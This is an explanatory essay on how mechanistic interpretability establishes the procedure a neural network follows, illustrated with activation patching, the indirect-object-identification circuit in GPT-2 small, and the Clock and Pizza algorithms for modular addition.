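# How to Establish an Algorithmic Explanation of a Neural Network's Behaviour

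## What an algorithmic explanation claims

An algorithmic explanation of a neural network's behaviour specifies the steps the network takes to turn an input into an output, their order, and how each step uses the result of the previous one. It has to be precise enough that someone who has never seen the network could carry out the steps on paper, or in a short program, and predict what the network will do.

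Ordinary software comes with an account of the steps it follows, because a programmer wrote them. A neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear functions, and training on examples sets the numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour, so it comes with no such account. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the missing account from the network's internal computation.

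Much of the field's published work doesn't identify the procedure a network follows. A researcher may show that some quantity can be worked out from the numbers inside a network, or may describe what one component does to its input. These findings are useful, but they can be correct while the procedure remains unknown.

### The forward pass

Most recent work is on the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. One run from text to probabilities is called a forward pass.

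The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token during training. Many models also add numbers that mark the token's position in the text. Each position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. A component reads from the stream when it takes the vector as input, and writes to it when it adds its output to the vector. The network's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes there while processing an input.

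The layers form a stack, and a standard layer has two blocks, starting with the attention block. This block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update the current position, the head compares that position's query with the keys at only the current and earlier positions, which gives a score for each. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the values. It then multiplies the average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

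Next, the feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function to each number (such as one that turns negative numbers into zero), multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, attention heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

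If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the whole layer comes to two lines:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The next layer receives h″. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

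These two lines also determine which components can influence which. A head in layer 5 reads the stream as it stands after layer 4, so it cannot use anything layer 9 adds. Two heads in the same layer both read h, so neither can use the other's result, but that layer's MLP can use both because it reads h′. The same limit applies across positions. A head in layer 5 at the twentieth token may attend to the third token, but it reads the third token's stream after layer 4. If a result first appears at the third token in layer 9, no position can use it until layer 10.

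*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states that the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only through the output, when the model emits a token that is added to the text and processed in a new pass.

Layers add to the residual stream and do not replace it, so a result can stay there for many layers before anything uses it. *Tracr* (2023), which describes a compiler that turns small programs into transformers, therefore treats the stream as a kind of memory. In the simplest case of two steps in sequence, a head in the first layer writes something that a head in the second layer then reads, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes. The layer in which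 a result appears shows the earliest point at which a later step could use it, but not whether any later step does.

### One function, two algorithms

A function, in the mathematical sense, says which output goes with which input. An algorithm says how to get from one to the other. Take the function that assigns to three numbers a, b and c the value (a+b)×c. One way to compute it is to add a and b and multiply the sum by c. Another is to multiply a by c, multiply b by c, and add the two products. For a=2, b=3 and c=4:

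| Procedure | First | Then | Intermediate values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-first | a+b | multiply the sum by c | 5 | 20 |
| Products-first | a×c and b×c | add the two products | 8 and 12 | 20 |

The distributive law guarantees that the two procedures give the same answer for every input. Even a million correct answers from a network would therefore give an observer no reason to prefer one procedure over the other. The procedures differ in their intermediate variables, the quantities computed on the way from input to output. Sum-first has one intermediate variable, which equals 5 here, while products-first has two and never computes 5.

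The same is true outside arithmetic. Every correct sorting algorithm puts a list into the same final order, and *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) gives this as a reason to train networks on the intermediate states of the sort as well as on the sorted list.

Mistakes are a partial exception, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits (Marr, 1982). Suppose a network multiplies reliably only when both factors are single digits. On (7+8)×4, sum-first needs 15×4 and will probably fail, whereas products-first needs only 7×4 and 8×4. A pattern of errors on such inputs would favour sum-first. The neuroscientist David Marr recounts in his book *Vision* that evidence of this kind, from experiments on human perception, was the main reason he and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for how the brain matches the images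 from the two eyes. They kept their account of what the brain was computing. Still, errors are only indirect evidence of the steps, and a network that makes few errors provides little of it.

In a transformer, the two procedures would also differ in where and in what order they could compute their intermediate results. Suppose the prompt is "(2+3)×4=" and each symbol is one token. The sum 5 could form at the position of the "3", which has access to everything up to that point. The products 8 and 12 cannot form before the position of the "4", because no earlier position has access to that number. Sum-first also requires the block that multiplies to come after the block that adds, whereas products-first can do both multiplications in the same layer but has to add in a later one. These constraints don't establish which procedure a trained network uses, but they do limit where one could look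 for each.

### Marr's three levels

Marr proposed that understanding any machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The level of computational theory covers what the machine does and why. The register adds, and addition is the right operation because people expect that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods does not change the total. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds, for example with Arabic numerals and the schoolbook method of adding the lowest digits first and carrying. The level of hardware covers what carries out the method, whether transistors or a child with a pencil.

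For a network that computes (a+b)×c, the function belongs to the level of computational theory, and whether the network adds or multiplies first belongs to the middle level. The particular heads, MLPs and weights belong to the hardware level, which later writers call "implementation".

The middle level covers both how the machine represents its quantities and the procedure that operates on them. People easily confuse the two, partly because they depend on each other. Multiplication is easier with Arabic numerals than with Roman numerals, so someone who knows which numerals are in use knows something about which methods are practical. But Marr also notes that a fixed representation often allows several algorithms. To compute (2 + 3) × 4, a network that represents 2, 3 and 4 in a well-understood format could first compute 5, or it could first compute 8 and 12. Someone who has found the format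 therefore still has to find the procedure. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls the study of representations "semantic interpretation" and the study of procedures "algorithmic interpretation".

In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) respond to critics who doubt that the middle level adds anything to a full description of the hardware. They argue that it supplies the organisation, since the same parts can do different things when connected differently. In the arithmetic example, an adder that feeds a multiplier can turn 2, 3 and 4 into (2+3)×4 = 20, while a multiplier that feeds an adder can turn them into 2+(3×4) = 14. A list of what each part does would be equally true of both machines.

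### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Three experimental tools come up throughout work on this subject.

A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to read a variable from a network's activations. To look for the sum a+b, the researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations at one layer and position, labels each record with the true value of a+b, and fits the probe, which is often linear. If the probe predicts the sum on inputs outside its training set, the sum is decodable at that layer and position. The network may still never have computed the sum, because a linear probe can add a and b itself if each is available in linear form.

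The other two tools interfere with the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines an intervention as fixing some activations at chosen values while the rest of the network runs as usual. In ablation, the researcher removes or blanks part of the computation, for example by replacing a component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs, and looks at what changes. If accuracy falls from 90% to 30%, the behaviour depended on that component in some way, but ablation does not show what the component supplied. For example, blanking either the place that holds the 5 or the place that holds c would ruin the answer.

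Activation patching is more specific because it replaces the activation it removes with one from another input. The network runs on the base input during the intervention, and the donor input, often called the "source", supplies the replacement. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives an example. The researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" (the donor) and stores the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" (the base) for comparison. In a third pass, the model runs on the German prompt again with one activation replaced by its stored French value. If the output shifts from Berlin towards Paris, the activation carried something that mattered to the answer.

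A researcher with a worked-out procedure can predict the exact result of a patch. Suppose the base run has a=2, b=3, c=4 and outputs 20, while the donor run has a=1, b=6, c=5 and outputs 35. The researcher believes that a certain activation holds the sum, and copies it from the donor run into the base run. Under sum-first, the output should be 7×4=28, which is not the correct answer for either input. If the activation instead holds a×c, as products-first would allow, the output should be 5+12=17. If the network does not use the activation, the output stays at 20.

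*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls the same operation an interchange intervention and uses it to build a theory of when a network implements a procedure. Roughly, a network implements a procedure when interventions on the procedure and on the matching activations have matching effects. This relation is called causal abstraction.

Altering a network's implementation can test a claim about its algorithm. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which applies Marr's scheme to language models, lists activation patching under implementation, and puts behavioural methods such as the study of errors under the algorithm. This sorts the tools by what they act on, but the claim being tested can be about another level. The prediction of 28, for example, comes from the sum-first algorithm and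 not from anything in the wiring.

### The parts of an algorithmic explanation

Geiger and colleagues give a convenient way to write down a procedure, as a set of variables, each with its possible values, and a set of mechanisms, each of which calculates one variable from others. To run the procedure, one sets the inputs and calculates the other variables in order of dependency. Sum-first has the inputs a, b and c, an intermediate variable s with the mechanism s=a+b, and an output y with the mechanism y=s×c.

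An algorithmic explanation of a network has to specify the algorithm's variables, including the intermediate ones, and which part of the activations represents each. Without that mapping, it only describes a way to do arithmetic, and no experiment on the network could provide evidence against it.

An algorithmic explanation has to state the operations at a definite level of detail. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One uses the remainder of a division, and the other finds that remainder by repeated subtraction. Any program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but not the reverse, since a program may find remainders another way. Similarly, "multiply s by c" could describe both a network that adds up c copies of s and one that has memorised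 a multiplication table. The explanation can leave this open, as long as nobody takes it as an account of how the network multiplies.

An algorithmic explanation also specifies the order of the steps, though often only partially. In sum-first, the network must compute s before y. In products-first, it must compute both products before the final addition, but their order relative to each other doesn't matter, so an experiment that found 8 in an earlier layer than 12 would not contradict products-first.

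The explanation must also specify which earlier results each step uses, which is easy to leave out. Suppose a network computes 5 in layer 4 and 20 in layer 9, but gets the 20 from a, b and c by a separate route that never uses the 5. Sum-first is false of this network, even though the network does the addition, represents the sum and does so before computing the product, because the step that produces the answer doesn't use that sum.

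Finally, the explanation has to specify which inputs it covers. A network might add first when all three numbers are single digits and do something else when they are larger, or when the question is written in words. Uneven behaviour is common enough for this to matter in practice. Ku and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Someone who worked out how GPT-4 arrived at 30 would still have had to check whether it took the same steps on the lists of 29.

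## Describing the parts and describing the procedure

Researchers can make detailed findings about a network without establishing the procedure it follows. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave", and presented their answer as a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which introduces software for finding circuits, describes the task as the most replicated in its literature and still uses Wang and colleagues' heads as the reference set.

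The test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and "Mary" scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the model on the same task, presumably because the model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score some other word, such as "the", above both. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it predicts that a name should come next.

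### Which heads take part

The simplest description is a list of components. Wang and colleagues listed 26 of the model's 144 heads. To test the list, they ablated all the other heads, replacing each one's output with its average over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This removes information about who did what but preserves the information that a name should come next. With only the 26 listed heads intact, the model retained 87% of the logit difference.

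The 87% figure depends heavily on the test method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-ran the test with other reasonable choices, such as cutting individual connections instead of whole heads, or substituting values from one other sentence instead of an average. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Even under the original method, 87% is an average over sentences on which the circuit does much better or much worse than the full model. Miller et al. concluded that a different method might have led to a different circuit.

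The list also leaves out the MLPs, because Wang and colleagues studied only attention. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model gave John the higher logit. The MLPs must therefore contribute something, but the list doesn't describe what they or the heads contribute.

### How the heads activate

A statistical description covers when and how strongly a component activates. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (numbered by layer, then head, both from zero) directly increase the score of "Mary". At the final position, their attention to "Mary" averages 0.59, while the attention of four heads in layers 7 and 8 to the second "John" averages 0.51.

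Attention weights show where a head reads, but the head's operation also depends on what it writes. A head that attends to "Mary" therefore does not necessarily copy "Mary" to the output. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way as the first three heads, but they write in the opposite direction, so they lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

Statistics may also not show how a component produces its attention pattern. Some heads in the circuit are induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This pattern can arise because an earlier head changes either the induction head's keys or its queries. Wang and colleagues had to intervene on both to find that, in these sentences, GPT-2 small relies on the keys.

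Firing rates and top-activating examples (the passages on which a component responds most strongly) have the same limits. Suppose a component is active on 12% of tokens and responds most strongly just after an opening bracket. It could be counting open brackets, preparing to predict a closing one, or marking the text as an aside, and the examples fit all three. They also over-represent whatever the component responds to most. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles, so a head's strongest examples may reflect a role unrelated to Mary and John.

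Automatic labelling turns such statistics into words. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) studied the signals that cause attention heads to attend where they do. They had a language model write a short description of the contexts in which each signal was strongest, then had a model judge whether the description fit those contexts better than random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals passed. A label that passes captures something true about where the signal is strong, but it may not describe what the network does with the signal. Franco and colleagues call their interpretations suggestive but not conclusive.

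### How the heads connect and what each one does

Describing the wiring means stating which component feeds which. Wang and colleagues traced it with path patching, which is activation patching confined to one route. Working backwards from the output, they first found the three heads that raise the score of "Mary", then four earlier heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) that affect those heads' queries. Next, they found the heads that supply the values these four read at the position of the second "John". Two of them attend to the first "John", and two are induction heads that attend to the word after it. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 110 connections in the whole circuit.

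A functional description says what one component does to its input. Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes by function, of which three do most of the work:

- Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before and record where.
- S-Inhibition Heads, active at the final position, make later heads attend less to "John" (the S stands for "subject").
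- Name Mover Heads, also active at the final position, copy the name they attend to into the output.

Some of these descriptions are better supported than others. Wang and colleagues tested the Name Movers' operation directly on many names. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what the head writes, and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. This was true more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the Duplicate Token Heads, they relied mainly on attention patterns, including patterns on random tokens. They note that they did not check from the weights whether these heads compare tokens or copy positions.

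### What passes between the heads

Someone could know all these functions and still not know what information the heads pass to each other. The S-Inhibition Heads could make later heads attend less to "John" in at least two ways, both of which would lead to "Mary". They might pass on the name, so that the Name Movers attend less to "John" wherever it occurs. Or they might pass on a position, so that the Name Movers attend less to that place in the sentence, whatever name is there.

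To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched the output of the S-Inhibition Heads from donor sentences in which they had altered the name, the position or both. Swapping the first "John" with "Mary", for example, keeps the repeated name but reverses the position that the message points to. The logit differences were:

| Name in the message | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("John") | 3.55 | −0.99 |
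| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name ("Mary") | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both messages exist, and the position message has the larger effect on the logit difference. Let P be 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and let T be 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name. The logit difference is then roughly 2.31P + 0.99T, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline. For example, when only the position is reversed, the predicted logit difference is −1.32 and the measured one is −0.99.

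This is a representational claim, a claim that a variable is encoded at a given place and in a given format. Changing the variable changed the output, which shows more than that the variable can be decoded. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that a later study, using a different method, confirmed the claims about what the heads pass on.

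The meaning of "position" has since been revised. Wang and colleagues expected the message to encode the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found that it depends on whether the first mention comes before or after the word "and". The revised explanation has the same heads, wiring and functions, but a different variable passes between the parts. Predicting the model's choice in a sentence with unusual spacing between the mentions would require knowing which variable it is.

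The signals a head receives can differ from one prompt to another while its function stays the same. Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying which earlier outputs cause each head to attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups, according to whether the indirect object came first ("Mary and John … John") or second ("John and Mary … John"). Head 9.9 is a Name Mover in both groups, but the signals that direct its attention differ so much between them that the signal vectors point in partly opposite directions.

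When the indirect object comes second, the automatic label for the key signal is "second item in a parallel pair". Four heads write this signal at the indirect object, head 8.6 writes the same signal at the final position, and head 9.9 attends where the two match. When the indirect object comes first, it can't be the second item, and the labels refer to more general cues about sentence structure. The wording of these labels is open to the same doubts as any automatic label. The vectors differ between the two groups however they are labelled, though this finding comes from comparing one representative circuit from each group. In both groups, head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, but the earlier steps would need a separate description for each group because the name is found in a different way.

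### The three-step procedure

Wang and colleagues also state a procedure that someone could carry out on paper:

1. Identify all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

This is an algorithmic claim, and it rests on three kinds of evidence together rather than on any single experiment. The first is the wiring, in which the duplicate-detecting heads feed the inhibiting heads, and the inhibiting heads feed the copying heads. The other two are the evidence about what passes between these heads and the 87% figure.

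The procedure yields an explicit prediction that the weaker descriptions don't. If both names occur twice, step 2 removes both and leaves nothing to output. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a line such as "Mary had a good day." The model then gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, compared with only 0.4% when the extra line repeated John instead. A second "Mary" therefore makes errors more common, as we would expect if the model relies on duplication. But the model still gets most of these sentences right, which the three steps don't explain.

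Nainani and colleagues tested this on similar sentences, on which the model preferred the correct name about 89% of the time. When run alone, the 26-head circuit outperformed the full model, with a logit difference of 2.72 against 2.12. When "Mary" occurred three times, the difference was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the full model. The circuit succeeded because the test had isolated it, which cut every route into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", so these heads could only flag John. In the full model, they also respond to the repeated "Mary".

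When Nainani and colleagues traced new circuits for these sentences, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when "Mary" occurred twice and 20 when it occurred three times. The heads' functions were also largely the same, even though the three steps don't describe the model's behaviour on these sentences.

A version closer to what the heads do would replace "remove" with "reduce attention to" and output whichever name keeps the most attention. That version can produce an output when both names are repeated, but to predict which name, it would have to specify how strongly each repetition counts. Nainani and colleagues explain part of this. The model does better when the indirect object comes first, and head 2.2, which attends mainly to whichever name came first, seems to be one place where the model treats the two repetitions differently. They leave the rest to future work.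 For sentences with one repeated name, the three steps are a fair outline of what the model does, though they describe the middle step too coarsely and omit the messages between steps.

### Two attempts to state the gap

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose five principles for moving from observations like these to claims about mechanisms, based on the history of neuroscience:

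1. Treat the choice of what to study (a neuron, a head, a circuit) as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that the network represents from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.
4. Distinguish the roles of components from their organisation.
5. Check which parts of the account stay the same across conditions, and revisit the first choice in that light.

They also give a more general warning, which underlies all five, that every such inference depends on how one measures. The varying scores of the 26 heads support this.

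Ablation shows that a component matters but not what it does, and the third principle extends this limit to interventions in general. Hu and colleagues give the example of the zebra finch, which immediately stops singing when one brain region is temporarily silenced but loses its song only temporarily when the same region is permanently damaged. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions downstream, so its effect did not reliably show what the silenced region itself did.

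Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Removing all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) mentions this behaviour as a difficulty for any method that intervenes on one component at a time.

Hu and colleagues advise researchers who want to establish a part's role to state its operation in advance and work out which later quantities should change and which should not. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments has this form. If the duplicate-detecting and induction heads supply a position, then patching in a different position should cause a large drop in performance, and patching in different names at the same positions should cause a small one. Changing the position caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching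 the S-Inhibition Heads directly, and changing the names caused less than 8%.

The fourth principle is about how the roles depend on one another. In an experiment on mice, neurons on both sides of the brain were active while the animal prepared a movement. The two sides might have worked independently, duplicated each other, or needed each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. They concluded that either side can sustain the plan and restore it in the other. An accurate description of what each side does would have left this out. Sentences with two repeated names are a similar case in GPT-2 small, because the heads kept their roles but the connections that mattered changed.

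A website called Mechanistic Validity, whose pages name no authors, proposes a finer division. It distinguishes seven "modes" of description and arranges six of them by how much they commit a researcher to. From least to most, these cover:

- which components take part
- how they connect
- what function each one performs
- what information they encode
- which procedure they carry out
- what problem the procedure solves, and why it is the right solution

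The page does not place the seventh mode, activation statistics, in the order. Each move up the order requires its own additional evidence. For example, to get from encoded information to a procedure, a researcher has to show the order of the procedure's steps, that they compose, and that together they suffice for the behaviour. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* calls it "level inflation" when a researcher reports a result about components as though it were about the procedure.

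This list of modes is useful as a checklist because it makes researchers state which kind of claim an experiment is meant to support. It is less convincing as a ranking, since a claim about information need not include one about functions. For example, a probe with good controls might show that a network encodes a sum at some position before anyone knows what any single attention head there does. It is safer to treat the modes as different kinds of claim, and an algorithmic explanation has to combine several of them.

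The proposal is also hard to apply consistently. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the Mary-and-John circuit first passes the circuit for having evidence that matches an algorithmic claim, but later concludes that the algorithmic claim has no valid evidence. The later conclusion comes from a table that rules out ablation and activation patching as evidence about algorithms, which conflicts with the site's own principle that the level of description belongs to the claim and not to the tool. The *Case Study* also reports that nobody had directly patched the link from the Duplicate Token Heads to the S-Inhibition Heads, although Wang and colleagues did patch it.

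### Would a complete account of the parts be enough?

Mechanistic Validity also makes the stronger claim that evidence for one mode is never evidence for a more committal one unless something is added. It holds that this follows from the logic of the claims.

A good objection to this is that the gap between parts and procedure exists only because published descriptions of the parts are incomplete. Suppose someone knew exactly what every component of a network does with every possible input, and where each output goes. They could work through the components in order for any sentence and obtain every intermediate result and the final answer. In the arithmetic example, once they knew that an adder feeds a multiplier, they would learn nothing more about the order of the steps from further experiments.

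Much of what happened with GPT-2 small supports the objection. "Copies the name it attends to" omits what determines where head 9.9 attends. An exact description of its function would cover both kinds of signal, and exact descriptions of the earlier heads would specify which one arrives. "Detects duplicates" was based on sentences with only one repeated name, so it did not cover how two repetitions would compete. Figures such as 0.59 are averages that hide differences between sentences. In each case a fuller description of the parts would have prevented the surprise, so the claim that the gap is a matter of logic is too strong.

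But the exact functions and full wiring of GPT-2 small have been public for years, in the form of the model's weights and code. Anyone with enough patience could run the model by hand and predict every completion, but they would see only long lists of numbers, with no indication that some of them represent the position of the first "John". A procedure has only a handful of variables, far fewer than the network has activations, so someone has to propose the variables and say which activations represent them. They can then use the weights to settle whether the proposal is correct, but the weights don't supply the proposal.

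The objection also doesn't justify an explanation that consists of a list of functions and a wiring diagram in the form researchers usually publish. Such a list contains verbal summaries, each roughly true over some set of inputs, and these don't combine the way exact functions do. If three steps each have a description that holds for 90% of inputs, and no two descriptions fail on the same input, all three hold for only 70% of inputs.

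## Stating the candidate procedure and its rivals

A network's weights don't supply a procedure, so a researcher has to propose one. The proposal has to be specific enough that some experimental result would count against it. "The network adds numbers the way a clock does" is too vague, because it leaves out which intermediate values the network computes and where. A testable hypothesis specifies the variables, the operations, their order, and where in the network each variable is held, just as a finished explanation does.

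Running the hypothesis as a short program on many inputs exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a verbal description. For example, the three-step account of GPT-2 small gives no output when both names occur twice. The program also gives the value of every intermediate variable on every input, which researchers need to predict the effect of a patch. Specifying the places in the network matters because people can otherwise test different claims under the same name, as happened with the Clock algorithm for modular addition.

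A procedure that matches the network's answers may not be the one the network uses, so the researcher also has to write down other procedures with the same outputs and look for a measurement that would distinguish them.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number n, the modulus. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12, just as six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers often train small networks on this task because they understand the mathematics completely and can run the network on every possible input. The network receives a and b and gives a score (logit) to every candidate answer c.

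In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an account of how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named that account the Clock and argued that very similar networks use a different procedure, the Pizza.

Both procedures place the numbers on a circle. Let w = 2πk/n, where the whole number k is the frequency. At k=1, the numbers from 0 to n−1 go round the circle once, like the hours on a clock face. The Clock has three steps:

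1. Replace a with the point (cos wa, sin wa) and b with the point (cos wb, sin wb).
2. Add the two angles by multiplying coordinates: cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
3. Score each c by cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc, which equals cos w(a+b−c).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct c, because the angle w(a+b−c) is then zero or a whole number of turns. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares step 3 to winding the clock back from a+b by each possible c.

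The Pizza starts from the same points but averages them:

1. Replace a and b with the same two points as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint of the two points, which is cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).
4. Score each c by multiplying these coordinates by cos wc and sin wc and adding, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

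The doubling is necessary because the midpoint lies at half the required angle, and possibly on the wrong side of the centre. With modulus 12 and k=1, 1+1 and 8+6 both equal 2, but their midpoints lie at 30° and 210°. Doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2. The answer therefore depends on which line through the centre the midpoint is closest to. These lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

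The procedures need different operations. The Clock has to multiply one input by the other, and attention can do this because its weights depend on the input. The Pizza needs only absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. An MLP can compute these with the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Zhong and colleagues trained two networks on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary learned attention and one whose attention gave every token the same fixed weight. In both, the learned vectors for the numbers formed circles, so finding these sine and cosine encodings can't show which procedure a network uses. A probe that finds cos w(a+b) after the MLP isn't decisive either, because the Pizza procedure also computes it, multiplied by an extra factor.

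### Where the predictions differ

That factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, is the only difference between the two final scores. To see its effect, one can pick inputs with the same a+b and different values of a−b. Modulo 12 and at the lowest frequency, the factor is |cos(π(a−b)/12)|. Both 8+6 and 10+4 equal 2:

| | 8+6 | 10+4 |
|---|---|---|
| Angles of the two points | 240° and 180° | 300° and 120° |
| Clock: sum of the angles | 60° | 60° |
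| Clock: score for 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock: score for 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Pizza: midpoint | (−0.75, −0.43) | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: score for 2 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Pizza: score for 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

The Clock treats 8+6 and 10+4 identically. The Pizza gets 8+6 right, but 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and all twelve candidate answers score zero.

The same pair gives a prediction for activation patching. Suppose a network has only this circle, and a researcher runs it on 8+6 but copies in the result of the doubling or angle-adding step from a donor run on 10+4. The correct answer to both questions is 2. If the network follows the Clock, the patch should change nothing, because the step gives the same result in both runs. If it follows the Pizza, the patch should still erase the answer.

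Trained networks usually have several circles, which hides the difference. Numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so one circle can work where another fails. Zhong and colleagues therefore removed all but one circle from the learned vectors. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero at particular values of a−b, as expected from the Pizza. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. In the learned-attention network, accuracy with one circle did not depend on a−b, and three circles were enough for 100%.

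This approach also applies to other tasks. Researchers write the rival procedures in the same notation, find a term that appears in only one of them, and choose inputs that vary this term while keeping everything else fixed. If the network might contain several copies of the procedure, they isolate one. Before the experiment, they should write down the predicted values and what results would count against every candidate.

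That last provision matters because the list of rivals may be incomplete. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or in more complicated curves, and they left for future study the procedures these networks use. A test that allowed only the Clock and the Pizza would still have labelled these networks as one or the other.

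### Two measures and what they establish

Zhong and colleagues turned the differences into two measures that a program can compute for any network trained on the task.

Gradient symmetricity compares two gradients, which describe how the score for c responds to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The measure is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so its gradients are identical. In the Clock, the gradient for a points at the angle w(c−b) and the gradient for b at w(c−a), so they usually differ.

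Distance irrelevance measures how little the score of the correct answer depends on a−b. It is the standard deviation of that score among inputs with the same a−b, averaged over all values of a−b and divided by the standard deviation over all inputs. In the Pizza, the score depends only on a−b, so the ratio is near zero. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as typical of the Pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the Clock.

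| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The values fit the names Zhong and colleagues gave the two networks, but they are stronger evidence for the Pizza than for the Clock. With constant attention, the two vectors reach the MLP as little more than a sum, so gradient symmetricity would be close to 100% whatever the MLP did next. A gradient symmetricity of 99.37% rules out the Clock but could come from any procedure that begins with the sum. The 0.17 supports the Pizza specifically, because it means that the correct answer's score varies with a−b, as the extra factor predicts.

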